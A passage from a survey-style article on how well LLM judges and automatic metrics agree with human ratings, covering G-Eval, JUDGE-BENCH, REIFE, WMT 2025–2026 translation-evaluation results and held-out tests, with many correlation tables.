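Liu, Iter and colleagues compared G-Eval with older metrics on both collections. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings on SummEval. It includes BARTScore, which scores a text by the average probability that a network called BART assigns to it.

| Evaluator | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
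| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 |
| BERTScore | 0.284 | 0.110 | 0.193 | 0.312 | 0.225 |
| BARTScore | 0.448 | 0.382 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.385 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

ROUGE-1 and BERTScore have less than half the average correlation with human ratings that G-Eval has when running on GPT-4. UniEval had higher correlations than G-Eval on all four criteria when G-Eval ran on GPT-3.5, but lower ones on all four when it ran on GPT-4, by 0.007 on coherence and 0.121 on relevance. UniEval's developers had trained it on these four criteria, while GPT-4 only received descriptions of them in a prompt. The fact that a general model matched a specialized one without that training is a better argument for replacing fixed-rubric metrics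 than the wide margin over ROUGE.

On Topical-Chat, the size of the lead depends on the statistic. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then Spearman.

| Criterion | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | UniEval | G-Eval with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.176 / 0.146 | 0.226 / 0.209 | 0.455 / 0.330 | 0.549 / 0.565 |
| Coherence | 0.193 / 0.203 | 0.214 / 0.233 | 0.602 / 0.455 | 0.594 / 0.605 |
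| Engagingness | 0.295 / 0.300 | 0.317 / 0.335 | 0.573 / 0.430 | 0.627 / 0.631 |
| Groundedness | 0.310 / 0.327 | 0.291 / 0.317 | 0.577 / 0.453 | 0.531 / 0.551 |
| Average | 0.243 / 0.244 | 0.262 / 0.273 | 0.552 / 0.417 | 0.575 / 0.588 |

G-Eval's overall correlation with human ratings is 0.17 higher than UniEval's by Spearman but only 0.02 higher by Pearson, and UniEval is ahead on coherence and groundedness by the latter measure. The wider gap should be treated with some caution because the two statistics are labeled Spearman and Kendall in the paper's caption but Pearson and Spearman in its text.

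A third collection, QAGS, covers only whether a summary is factually consistent with its article. BERTScore's Spearman correlation with human judgments was 0.505 on summaries that stay close to the article's wording and 0.008 on summaries that rephrase more freely. The corresponding correlations were 0.685 and 0.537 for G-Eval with GPT-4, and 0.662 and 0.488 for UniEval.

Liu, Iter and colleagues also reported that G-Eval was biased toward news summaries written by GPT-3.5. It gave them higher average scores than summaries by freelance writers, even in the group where human judges had preferred the writers' versions. The judges hardly agreed with one another on these comparisons, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

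### Twenty datasets

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested how far such results carry over to other data. They ran 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their benchmark of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 rated items. When the original raters' instructions were available, the models received them too, and were also told to answer with a label and no explanation. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman correlation for graded scores.

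GPT-4o had an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 and an average kappa of 0.28, but the individual results vary widely, as this selection shows. "Best model" means the best of the six models that nearly always gave a usable answer.

| Dataset and judgment | GPT-4o | Best model | One rater against all | Human alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural: which response follows the instruction (kappa) | 0.84 | 0.84 | – | – |
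| Recipes: six qualities (Spearman) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| QAGS: factual consistency (kappa) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| DailyDialog: plausibility of a reply (Spearman) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| NewsRoom: four summary qualities (Spearman) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| SummEval: four summary qualities (Spearman) | 0.35 | 0.54 | – | – |
| Topical-Chat: four reply qualities (Spearman) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
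| Persona-Chat: four reply qualities (Spearman) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| DICES-990: safety of a reply (kappa) | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The fourth column measures how well one person's ratings match the combined ratings of everyone who rated the same items. Bavaresco and colleagues treat it as an estimate of the highest score a model could reach. It is a loose bound because the combined rating includes the person's own. If three people give unrelated scores with the same spread, each person's scores still have a correlation of 1/√3, or 0.58, with the average of the three. Topical-Chat's 0.56 is close to that value, and its alpha of 0.08 also suggests that its raters shared almost no standard.

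That is hard to reconcile with G-Eval's result on ratings from the same source, since no evaluator can predict the average of ratings that have nothing in common. The two teams used overlapping but different sets of criteria, and they may have processed the ratings differently. G-Eval also averaged 20 sampled ratings, while JUDGE-BENCH took one. On SummEval, GPT-4o failed to give a usable answer about 13% of the time, and the JUDGE-BENCH team replaced those answers with random labels. Correlations from different studies therefore can't be compared directly, even on the same texts.

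GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 agreed most closely with human ratings on verbosity and on acceptability, meaning whether a reply is plausible in its conversation. Two Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency, and every model did poorly on engagingness. Agreement was among the lowest on toxicity and safety, partly because models refused to judge. GPT-4o gave usable labels for only 35% of one set of medical questions, so its kappa of 0.01 there reflects refusals as much as poor judgment.

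All the models correlated more strongly with non-experts than with experts, and agreed more with human ratings on human-written text than on machine-written text. Both patterns weaken the case for replacing human raters with LLMs, since expert ratings cost more and the text being evaluated is usually machine-written. However, the groups consist largely of different datasets, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

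### Long answers, stories, mathematics and everyday instructions

Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators*, gave the LLM evaluator task-specific criteria. They collected 200 outputs for each of three tasks: long answers that a five-year-old should understand, short stories, and solutions to school mathematics problems. Five people scored these outputs on each criterion and overall. For another 252 everyday instructions, such as writing an email or a film review, they used existing public expert ratings.

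GPT-3.5 scored the outputs using two prompts. The direct prompt asked for an overall score. The step-by-step prompt asked for an explanation and a score for one criterion at a time, then for an overall score. On long answers, the step-by-step prompt raised the Pearson correlation with human overall scores from 0.13 to 0.41. On stories, Pearson rose from 0.20 to 0.28, but Spearman fell slightly, from 0.22 to 0.20. In mathematics, the direct prompt gave every solution the same score, so the correlation was undefined, and the step-by-step prompt gave a correlation of −0.02. GPT-3.5 rated nearly every solution as free of errors, regardless of whether it contained any.

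The step-by-step correlations for single criteria were:

| Task | Pearson correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Long answers | Engagement 0.50, accuracy 0.41, coherence 0.39, comprehensibility 0.29, use of analogies 0.26 |
| Stories | Common sense 0.27, language 0.26, relevance 0.25, coherence 0.24, creativity 0.13, length 0.12 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model handles general qualities of language well but has trouble with creativity, analogies and numbers. The story results fit this conclusion better than the long-answer results, in which agreement on comprehensibility, a very general quality, is barely higher than agreement on the use of analogies. Agreement is lowest of all for length, which a few lines of code could check without error.

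How good these numbers are depends on how well people agree with each other. On long answers, pairs of human raters had an average correlation of 0.40, while GPT-3.5's correlation with the raters was 0.21. On stories, the figures were 0.45 and 0.35. On the everyday instructions, GPT-3.5 correlated more strongly with people (0.37) than people did with each other (0.23).

The team also had GPT-3.5 write criteria, which three researchers then reviewed. They approved 57% of its criteria for long answers and 55% for stories, but only 25% for mathematics and 16% for the everyday instructions. They deleted most of the others as unnecessary and found few omissions. Unnecessary criteria can distort a score, and one of these would have lowered the score of a brief description of period dramas for lack of creativity.

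The failure on mathematics reflects the models available at the time. In JUDGE-BENCH a year later, GPT-4o had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with human ratings of reasoning on problems from the same mathematics collection. In 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff, in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten newer models the correct answers to 600 very hard questions and asked them whether another model's answers were right. The judges were correct 96.5% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the labels for most questions came from near-unanimous votes among the judges themselves.

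Models from 2023 had more trouble judging narrow requests about long documents. In *KIWI* (Xu, Lo et al., 2024), people with experience in language research asked models to revise answers to research questions, then rated 1,260 of the revisions. A typical request was to cut an answer to at most six paragraphs or to add a particular sentence at the end. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a revision had followed the request was 12 percentage points below the rate at which people agreed with each other, even with ten worked examples in the prompt.

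### The model matters more than the procedure

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a judge's model or its prompting procedure has more influence by combining each of 25 open models with each of 15 procedures, producing 375 evaluators. Each evaluator read an instruction and two responses, then had to pick the response that people thought followed the instruction better. The team ran every pair in both orders. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

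Accuracy varied more between models than between evaluation procedures. Average accuracy across procedures ranged from 50.3% for Gemma-2B to 84.2% for Llama-3.1-405B, while the procedures' averages across models ranged from 60.8% to 67.9%. Asking directly for a verdict gave 66.2%, asking the model to reason first gave 65.6%, and debates among several simulated judges gave about 62%. The models also ranked in almost the same order under each procedure, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between their accuracy when asked directly and their average accuracy.

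In all 15 procedures, the model judged which response followed the instruction better. The procedures differed in how the model should reach its answer, so this result doesn't show that the wording of a criterion is unimportant.

The same study also tested two reward models, a newer kind of fixed-rubric metric. A reward model is a network that learns from preference data to give a response a single quality score. The two reached 81.3% and 81.1%. The best language model, GPT-4o, reached 85.7%, but only seven of the 38 language models tested with the plain request beat both reward models.

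On MT-Bench, human agreement was 81% and Llama-3.1-405B averaged 81.4%. On LLMBar-Natural, the figures were 90% and 94.1%. On LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of pairs built to mislead LLM judges, they were 95% and 81.3%. The fourth dataset kept only pairs on which all annotators agreed.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment suggests that the choice of model still mattered most in 2026. Besides the question-answering test, they combined each of their ten models with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, and had the resulting judges rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity. The model was again the largest source of variation. These tasks are simpler than judging the quality of a long text, so they only partly confirm the pattern. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also cite an analysis that found fewer than 8% of text-generation studies with an LLM judge had checked it against people.

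### Judges in 2025 and 2026

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) appears to be the largest comparison of this kind from 2025 or 2026 by number of judges. It tests 54 language models as judges on 1,994 samples from six question-answering benchmarks, with each sample rated by three experts. It has far more judges than JUDGE-BENCH but covers a narrower range of tasks. It measures agreement with both Pearson correlation and Cohen's kappa, which can differ sharply. For example, a judge that scores every answer exactly one point too high has a perfect correlation with the experts but a kappa of zero or less.

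Progress is clearest in story evaluation. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three people rated 200 stories on criteria from narrative theory. Gemini-3-Flash had an average Spearman correlation of 0.44 with the median of their ratings, while two smaller models specialised in evaluation had 0.30 and 0.25. On average, each annotator had a correlation of 0.40 with the median of the other two. This is a fairer comparison than the JUDGE-BENCH bound because the median excludes the annotator's own rating, but it slightly favours Gemini because a median of three ratings is less noisy than a median of two.

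*PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports less encouraging results from tests of judges on five criteria in several languages. For each criterion, the judges had to predict which of two responses people preferred or whether they called it a tie. Choosing the most common label gives 66.0% accuracy, and only Gemini-2.5-Pro exceeded that. Most human verdicts on safety and truthfulness were ties, and the judges predicted too few of them. Gemini-2.5-Pro led in 12 combinations of language and criterion, and eight other judges, some of them small, led in the rest.

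LLM judges can agree with one another without agreeing with human raters. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges rated legal reasoning about human rights cases. They agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did (whose alpha was 0.41), but their scores followed a different pattern from the annotators' scores.

A moderate correlation can also hide disagreement about particular texts. Cong and colleagues had 17 open models rate summaries from SummEval and used a statistical model to separate the quality of each summary from the strictness of the raters and the difficulty of each criterion. Across all raters and judges, the Spearman correlation between human and LLM estimates of quality was 0.37. With only the experts and the seven largest judges, it was 0.69. They then measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion deviated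 from the statistical model's predictions. The correlation between human and LLM deviations was only 0.09 in both comparisons. LLM ratings were especially erratic on consistency with the article, and human ratings on coherence. An LLM evaluator could therefore rank summaries reasonably well but be unreliable on cases that people find easy.

### What a correlation cannot show

An evaluator can agree with human ratings without using the criterion in its prompt, because ratings of different qualities tend to rise and fall together. A capable writer usually produces text that is fluent, relevant and coherent. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), human raters' scores for different traits of the same school essays correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. The paper attributes most of this correlation to real links between writing skills.

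Suppose human scores on any two criteria have a correlation of 0.6, and one general quality accounts for all of that correlation. An evaluator that measured this general quality perfectly and ignored its instructions would have a correlation of √0.6, or 0.77, with human scores on every criterion. That is higher than any of G-Eval's correlations on SummEval or Topical-Chat. If the evaluator had a correlation of only 0.65 with general quality, its correlation with human scores on every criterion would be 0.65 × 0.77 = 0.50.

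On SummEval, BARTScore's average correlation with human ratings is 0.385, nearly as high as the 0.401 of G-Eval with GPT-3.5. G-Eval's prompt describes each criterion, while BARTScore uses no criteria and, like perplexity, depends on how predictable a text is. When Liu, Iter and colleagues removed the criterion descriptions from GPT-4's prompt, its average correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.479, still just above UniEval's. GPT-4 may well have used the descriptions, but most of its agreement with human ratings didn't depend on them.

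A reference can also lead a judge to agree with human ratings even when the criterion has little effect. In *RAVEL* (2026), a benchmark of writing tasks, a high-quality reference contributed more to this agreement than the rubric did.

A better test would compare the evaluator's scores with human scores on other criteria as well as the one it was asked to judge. If its fluency scores have a correlation of 0.50 with human fluency scores and 0.49 with human relevance scores, then asking for fluency has made almost no difference. Psychologists call the ability to distinguish between qualities discriminant validity, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that LLM judges often lack it, for example by confusing fluency with relevance. Another approach is to edit the text and check whether the verdict changes when it should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that judges that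 stayed stable under irrelevant edits still missed most of the changes that should have altered their verdicts.

Agreement with existing ratings may also be high because people and models share a bias, as Bavaresco and colleagues point out, or because the ratings were in a model's training data. JUDGE-BENCH marks both SummEval and NewsRoom as possibly leaked.

LLMBar's adversarial pairs come closest to separating general quality from instruction-following, because the worse response in each pair looks attractive but doesn't do what the instruction asks. In Liu, Shi and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 82.5% of the natural pairs but only 36.4% of the adversarial ones, well below the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4o scored 97.5% and 84.5%. Both models look competent on the natural pairs, but the gap between them grows from 15 percentage points there to 48 on the adversarial pairs.

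## Machine translation, where both kinds face the same human ratings

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest for evaluators alongside its contest for translation systems. Research teams enter metrics and LLM judges, the organisers add standard baselines, and all of them score the same translations. The organisers then compare these scores with human ratings. Leaked ratings are less of a worry than with SummEval, because WMT uses new source texts each year and teams submit their scores before the ratings come out.

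The annotators follow a fixed error scheme, so the contest tests only the first sense of replacement, in which an LLM takes over a metric's job and the standard stays the same.

### The 2025 contest

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 evaluators on 16 language pairs, up from three pairs the year before. They used software to pick source texts that are hard to translate, and many segments were as long as a paragraph. Around 20 systems translated the texts in each language pair. Professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of the pairs, all except English to Italian and English to Maasai, which had no references.

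Annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA) for most language pairs and MQM for two. In ESA, they marked minor and major errors as in MQM, but did not sort them into categories, and then set a slider between 0 (broken) and 100 (perfect). An ESA score is a person's overall judgment after looking for errors, whereas an MQM score is a sum of penalties.

The organisers scored evaluators on how well they ranked whole translation systems, using soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for confidence as well as order. An evaluator with no information scores about 0.5, because it gives even odds for every pair of systems while the human scores usually show a clear winner.

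At the segment level, the organisers used pairwise accuracy on translations of the same source, counting agreement with the annotators on ties as correct. Many metrics almost never give two texts the same score, so the organisers treated small differences as ties, using the threshold that made each evaluator most accurate. Suppose annotators give three translations 90, 90 and 60. A metric that gives them 82, 80 and 55 gets two of the three pairs right without a threshold and all three with a threshold of 5. A judge that gives each of them 80 gets one pair right with any threshold, because a threshold cannot separate equal scores.

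Twelve of the evaluators were general-purpose LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. The organisers gave them all the same short prompt, with no worked examples and no reference. GEMBA-v2 prompts a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini. TASER prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and has versions with and without a reference. The fixed-rubric metrics included YiSi-1, which compares embeddings much as BERTScore does and gives rare words more weight. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

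| Evaluator | Type | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted LLM | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER, with reference | Prompted LLM | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER, no reference | Prompted LLM | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted LLM | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Prompted LLM | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
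| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Trained; sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Trained; sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

At the system level, the best prompted LLMs beat every fixed-rubric metric. GPT-4.1 finished 0.138 ahead of MetricX-25, even though Google's team had trained MetricX-25 on years of translation ratings and GPT-4.1 had no such training beyond whatever its general training contained. Weaker LLMs did much worse, with Aya Expanse 8B at 0.576 and Mistral 7B at 0.527, both far below BLEU. UvA-MT, which scores a translation by its average token probability, as GPTScore does, got 0.466, less than an evaluator that isn't given the translation.

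At the segment level, the order nearly reversed. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the first three ranks, and Claude 4 fell behind almost every metric it had beaten. But most of the margins were small. YiSi-1 scored only 0.028 above MetricX-25, with GEMBA-v2 between them.

With a reference, TASER came second at the system level and was only 0.009 behind YiSi-1 at the segment level, which complicates the idea that LLMs are good at ranking systems and metrics are good at ranking segments. Without a reference, its segment-level accuracy was 0.050 lower. All the leading segment-level metrics use a reference, while GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and GEMBA-v2 do not, so the table compares evaluators that had different information. None of the evaluators that the organisers list as reference-free beat GEMBA-v2 on segments. In the two language pairs where no evaluator had a reference, GEMBA-v2 and MetricX-25 were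 level on segments (0.512 and 0.514), and GEMBA-v2 was far ahead on systems (0.764 to 0.583).

Some of the LLMs' trouble with segments may come from the tied ratings that G-Eval was designed to avoid, since a tie counts as a mistake whenever the annotators saw a difference. Averaging over hundreds of segments removes the problem at the system level. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that GEMBA-v2 scores each segment ten times and combines the results, which produces finer differences. Consistent with this explanation, GEMBA-v2 beat the full-size GPT-4.1 on segments but lost to it on systems. The two also used different prompts, so repeated scoring may not be the only cause.

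### Evaluators that see only part of the input

The two Sentinel metrics are deliberately given incomplete information. Sentinel-src predicts a translation's quality from the source text alone, and Sentinel-cand from the translation alone. If either does well, the contest rewards something other than comparing a translation with its source.

Sentinel-src gives every translation of a source the same score, so at the segment level it can be right only when the annotators also gave a tie. Its system-level result is close to the 0.5 of an uninformed evaluator, as expected. COMETKiwi, a trained metric that reads both source and translation, scored only 0.526, which suggests that it could barely rank the systems by quality.

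Lavie and colleagues note that the Sentinels ranked low throughout. But Sentinel-cand had a higher segment-level accuracy than any of the 12 LLMs that used the organisers' prompt. It cannot detect whether a translation changes a date or leaves out a sentence, and has to rely on features such as fluency, which presumably tend to accompany faithfulness. An accuracy of around 0.49 therefore doesn't show that an evaluator has checked the meaning. GPT-4.1 may well check it, but its segment-level result doesn't establish that.

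### Why the old metrics did so well

A year earlier, with MQM ratings of three language pairs, trained metrics had performed best. The organisers call the 2025 result surprising and suggest several causes: harder source texts, longer and fewer segments, and more variation in both the languages and the quality of the translations. They also note that trained metrics do worse in unfamiliar domains and tend to give scores close to what is typical for a language, so a good translation can score too low if translations into that language are usually poor.

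Their choice of statistic was one explanation they could test, so they recalculated the system-level results with ordinary pairwise accuracy, which ignores confidence. The results for most evaluators changed by less than 0.01.

The choice of texts may have helped the overlap metrics. The organisers used chrF to find the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most, and annotators rated only those. This saved annotators from rating near-identical translations, but it also selected inputs with large differences in wording, which is what overlap metrics measure.

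The quality of the references mattered too. Annotators ranked the human reference above every machine translation in five language pairs, but near the middle in three others, such as English to Russian, where it ranked between ninth and eleventh of 19. System-level accuracy was lower in those three pairs than in the other five, by 0.163 for YiSi-1 and 0.152 for chrF. The difference was 0.043 for COMET-22, which uses the source as well as the reference, and 0.030 for GPT-4.1, which was given no reference.

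The groups contain different languages, which confounds this comparison. Command R7B, a small LLM that also saw no references, gained 0.201 in the group with poor references, probably because that group consists of translations into Russian, Chinese and German, while the other includes Estonian and Icelandic. Still, language alone does not easily explain why chrF lost 0.15 while many LLMs gained. A team with mediocre references has good reason to prefer a prompted LLM for ranking systems.

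### When translation systems train on the metric

Developers increasingly use metrics to build translation systems as well as to test them. They can reward a system in training for high scores, or have it produce several candidate translations and keep the one with the highest score. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that the translation contest's automatic ranking might favour systems that choose among candidates in this way, and said that human ratings would replace it.

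Lavie and colleagues measured the effect by repeating the system-level analysis without the systems that might have been trained on a metric. This left mainly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services.

| Evaluator | All systems | Without metric-tuned systems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 | +0.112 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | +0.045 |
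| GEMBA-v2 | 0.811 | 0.819 | +0.008 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 | −0.002 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | −0.003 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.009 |

A system trained on COMET learns to produce whatever COMET scores highly, including things that people don't value, so COMET ranks it too high. Removing such systems halved the gap between COMET-22 and GPT-4.1, from 0.140 to 0.070. A good part of COMET-22's poor result therefore came from systems tuned to it, but even without them it remained slightly behind YiSi-1 and chrF.

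Sentinel-cand gained the most, although it is an unlikely target because it ignores the source. It uses the same pretrained network as COMET-22 and was trained on similar ratings, so it may well favour the same translations. If so, a team cannot avoid the problem by training on one COMET-like metric and reporting another. The organisers advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

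The stability of GEMBA-v2 and GPT-4.1 doesn't prove that LLM judges resist this kind of tuning. Developers may have trained on COMET more often because it is free to download and takes little compute to run millions of times. A team can use a GEMBA prompt as a reward in the same way. But a user can change an LLM judge's prompt or model for the final test, which makes it easier to keep the evaluator used for testing separate from the one used for training.

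### Very bad translations

Segment-level accuracy gives equal weight to a pair in which one translation is slightly better and a pair in which one is useless. Many users care more about finding the useless one. In 2025, some systems wrote standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian Arabic, mixed several languages when asked for Bhojpuri, or wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. The organisers tested whether evaluators could pick out the translations that annotators had scored below 10 out of 100. They measured this with F1, using the best possible cut-off score for each evaluator.

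| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| YiSi-1 | 79% | 43% | 47% |
| MetricX-25 | 77% | 37% | 49% |
| GEMBA-v2 | 76% | 25% | 29% |

Claude 4 had the best average of the automatic evaluators across six languages, although it had one of the lowest segment-level accuracies in the main contest. It seems to be good at identifying very bad translations but poor at ranking translations of similar quality. The Arabic figures are not very informative, because so many of the translations were bad that Sentinel-src reached 76% without access to any of them. In Bhojpuri and Serbian, the second annotator was clearly better than every automatic evaluator.

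GEMBA-v2's low figures show that an evaluator can be among the best on average and still miss an error that any speaker of the language would notice. An instruction to check the language and script first might fix much of this.

### The 2026 contest

WMT (2026) listed 21 language pairs for that year and switched to contrastive ESA, in which annotators rate several translations of a text together. It also planned to generate references automatically or by correcting machine translations, instead of having people translate from scratch. WMT encouraged teams to consult the instructions given to the translation systems, such as those on formality and voice. Unlike chrF, an LLM judge can take these instructions as input.

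The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the organisers' findings with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". *Hy-MT3*, by Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), reprints some of the results and adds the team's own evaluator, TransRubric, which prompts an LLM to list errors by type and severity and then give a score. The results cover the eight language pairs that WMT asked every team to prioritise.

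| Evaluator | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| TransRubric with Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The LLMs' disadvantage at the segment level did not persist. Gemini 3.6 Flash led COMET-22 there by 0.126 without a reference translation. At the system level, it led chrF by only 0.034.

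Better models are probably one reason, but the test also changed. The segment-level column now shows Pairwise Difference Pearson. For each pair of translations, the organisers take the difference between the two human scores and the difference between the evaluator's two scores, then correlate these differences over all pairs. A judge that ties two translations the annotators scored two points apart loses very little, whereas under the 2025 measure it could lose all credit for the pair. That should help LLMs that give coarse scores. The old metrics also changed order, though the metrics themselves stayed the same. BERTScore was just ahead of COMET-22 on segments in 2025 and 0.114 behind it in 2026. So comparing the two years' results doesn't reliably show how much LLM judges improved.

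Tencent's selection also omits MetricX, so we can't tell from it how far behind the best trained metrics are. The gemba-poly entry, which prompts an older open model, finished below chrF on both measures, even though the Hunyuan team write that all LLM-based evaluators clearly outperformed conventional metrics. Smaller models can do well, as the organisers' subtitle suggests. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to produce a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation in one pass, and found that they beat traditional neural metrics at the system level.

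### How much the prompt adds

TransRubric and the plain Gemini entry use the same model, so comparing them gives some idea of how much a detailed rubric helps. TransRubric was 0.008 better at the segment level and 0.004 worse at the system level. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and TransRubric's developers ran it themselves on the contest's test set, outside the official competition.

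In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) reached a similar view on practical grounds. They tested six prompting strategies on earlier English-to-Chinese and English-to-German WMT data, looking for prompts that separate error-free translations from faulty ones. When two options performed alike, they chose the cheaper one. With the prompt they selected, GPT-5.4 gives a score without listing errors, justifying the score or using extended reasoning. Scoring the full 2026 test set used 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens.

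FACET, the entry by Kim, Park and Kim, takes the opposite approach and divides the work among three prompts. One compares the source with the translation for accuracy, another checks the fluency of the translation alone, and the last checks the whole translated document for inconsistent names and terms. Removing the consistency check changed 10.1% of the 26,885 segment scores but did not change the ranking of the translation systems. A criterion can thus change many segment scores without affecting the ranking, so a contest that compares only system rankings would not show whether the evaluator had applied it.

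FACET also ranked human-corrected machine translations first and human translations written from scratch fifteenth in the two language pairs that included both. Its developers, writing before the human ratings came out, could not tell whether the corrected versions were more polished or whether the LLM gives higher scores to translations that stay close to the source. Human annotators in the 2025 contest also placed from-scratch translations in the middle of the rankings in three language pairs, which makes the first explanation more plausible.

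### People as a yardstick

The Hunyuan team also compared TransRubric with ten annotators who had majored in English. Each annotator scored three translations of each of 217 texts, and translation experts revised these scores and averaged them to make a gold standard. TransRubric, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B as judges, agreed with the gold standard on 59.9% of pairs. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and the best of them reached 61.3%. The gold standard favours the annotators because it is built from their scores. But agreement was low throughout, and an evaluator that predicts the average of such uncertain judgments better than most people do may still be a poor guide to any one translation.

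The team describe TransRubric as far more consistent than people. Its ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the ten annotators. However, the first figure measures variation across repeated runs of a single evaluator, while the second measures disagreement among ten people. One annotator scoring the same text ten times would probably vary less than ten annotators do. Low variation also doesn't rule out bias, since an evaluator can repeat the same error in every run.

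The main results in *Hy-MT3* give some reason to worry that DeepSeek favours its own translations. TransRubric, with the same two judges, ranks DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its reasoning mode first, at 94.1 out of 100, and Kimi K3.1 Pro second, at 92.1. When a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the same translations with a GEMBA prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 came first and DeepSeek fourth. The prompts differ as well as the judge models, so the change in ranking may have other causes.

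## Tests on tasks and criteria left out of training

In the WMT contest, every evaluator has to reproduce the same standing error scheme. An instruction-driven evaluator has a harder task, because it is supposed to score text sensibly on criteria it was not trained on. Researchers test this by leaving part of the data out of training and measuring agreement on that part. An evaluator that applies the instruction should do almost as well on an unfamiliar criterion as on familiar ones, while one that has only learned what good summaries look like should do badly.

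How much a good result proves depends on what the researchers left out.

| What is new | Example | What can still carry over from training |
|---|---|---|
| Items | More summaries from the same collection | The criteria, the raters' habits and the style of the systems |
| Dataset | Summaries from another collection, with other raters | The criteria |
| Criterion | How inquisitive a chatbot is | Similar criteria and the type of text |
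| Task family | Hotel descriptions written from data, after training on chat and summaries | General qualities such as fluency |
| Language or profession | Hospital letters, after training on news and chat | General qualities, if the profession values them |

Some tests fit more than one row. For example, a team can try a new criterion on a familiar dataset and also change the answer format or the systems that wrote the texts.

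### New items and new questions

RuAE, the evaluator that Meng and Mao trained to reason with learned rules, has been given only the easiest of these tests. They split each of four datasets into training and test parts, so RuAE always trained on ratings from the same source as the test ratings. For SummEval, they also averaged the four human ratings of each summary into one score, so the test didn't measure whether RuAE could distinguish coherence from fluency. Its Spearman correlation with these averages was 0.47, compared with 0.44 for BARTScore, which uses no criteria.

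RuAE led on school essays but did worse than a general model, QwQ-32B, at predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews. Its average error was 0.37 stars, compared with 0.22 for QwQ-32B, which was not trained on the reviews. Meng and Mao took their essays from two of the eight questions in a public collection, and the other six could have provided a harder test.

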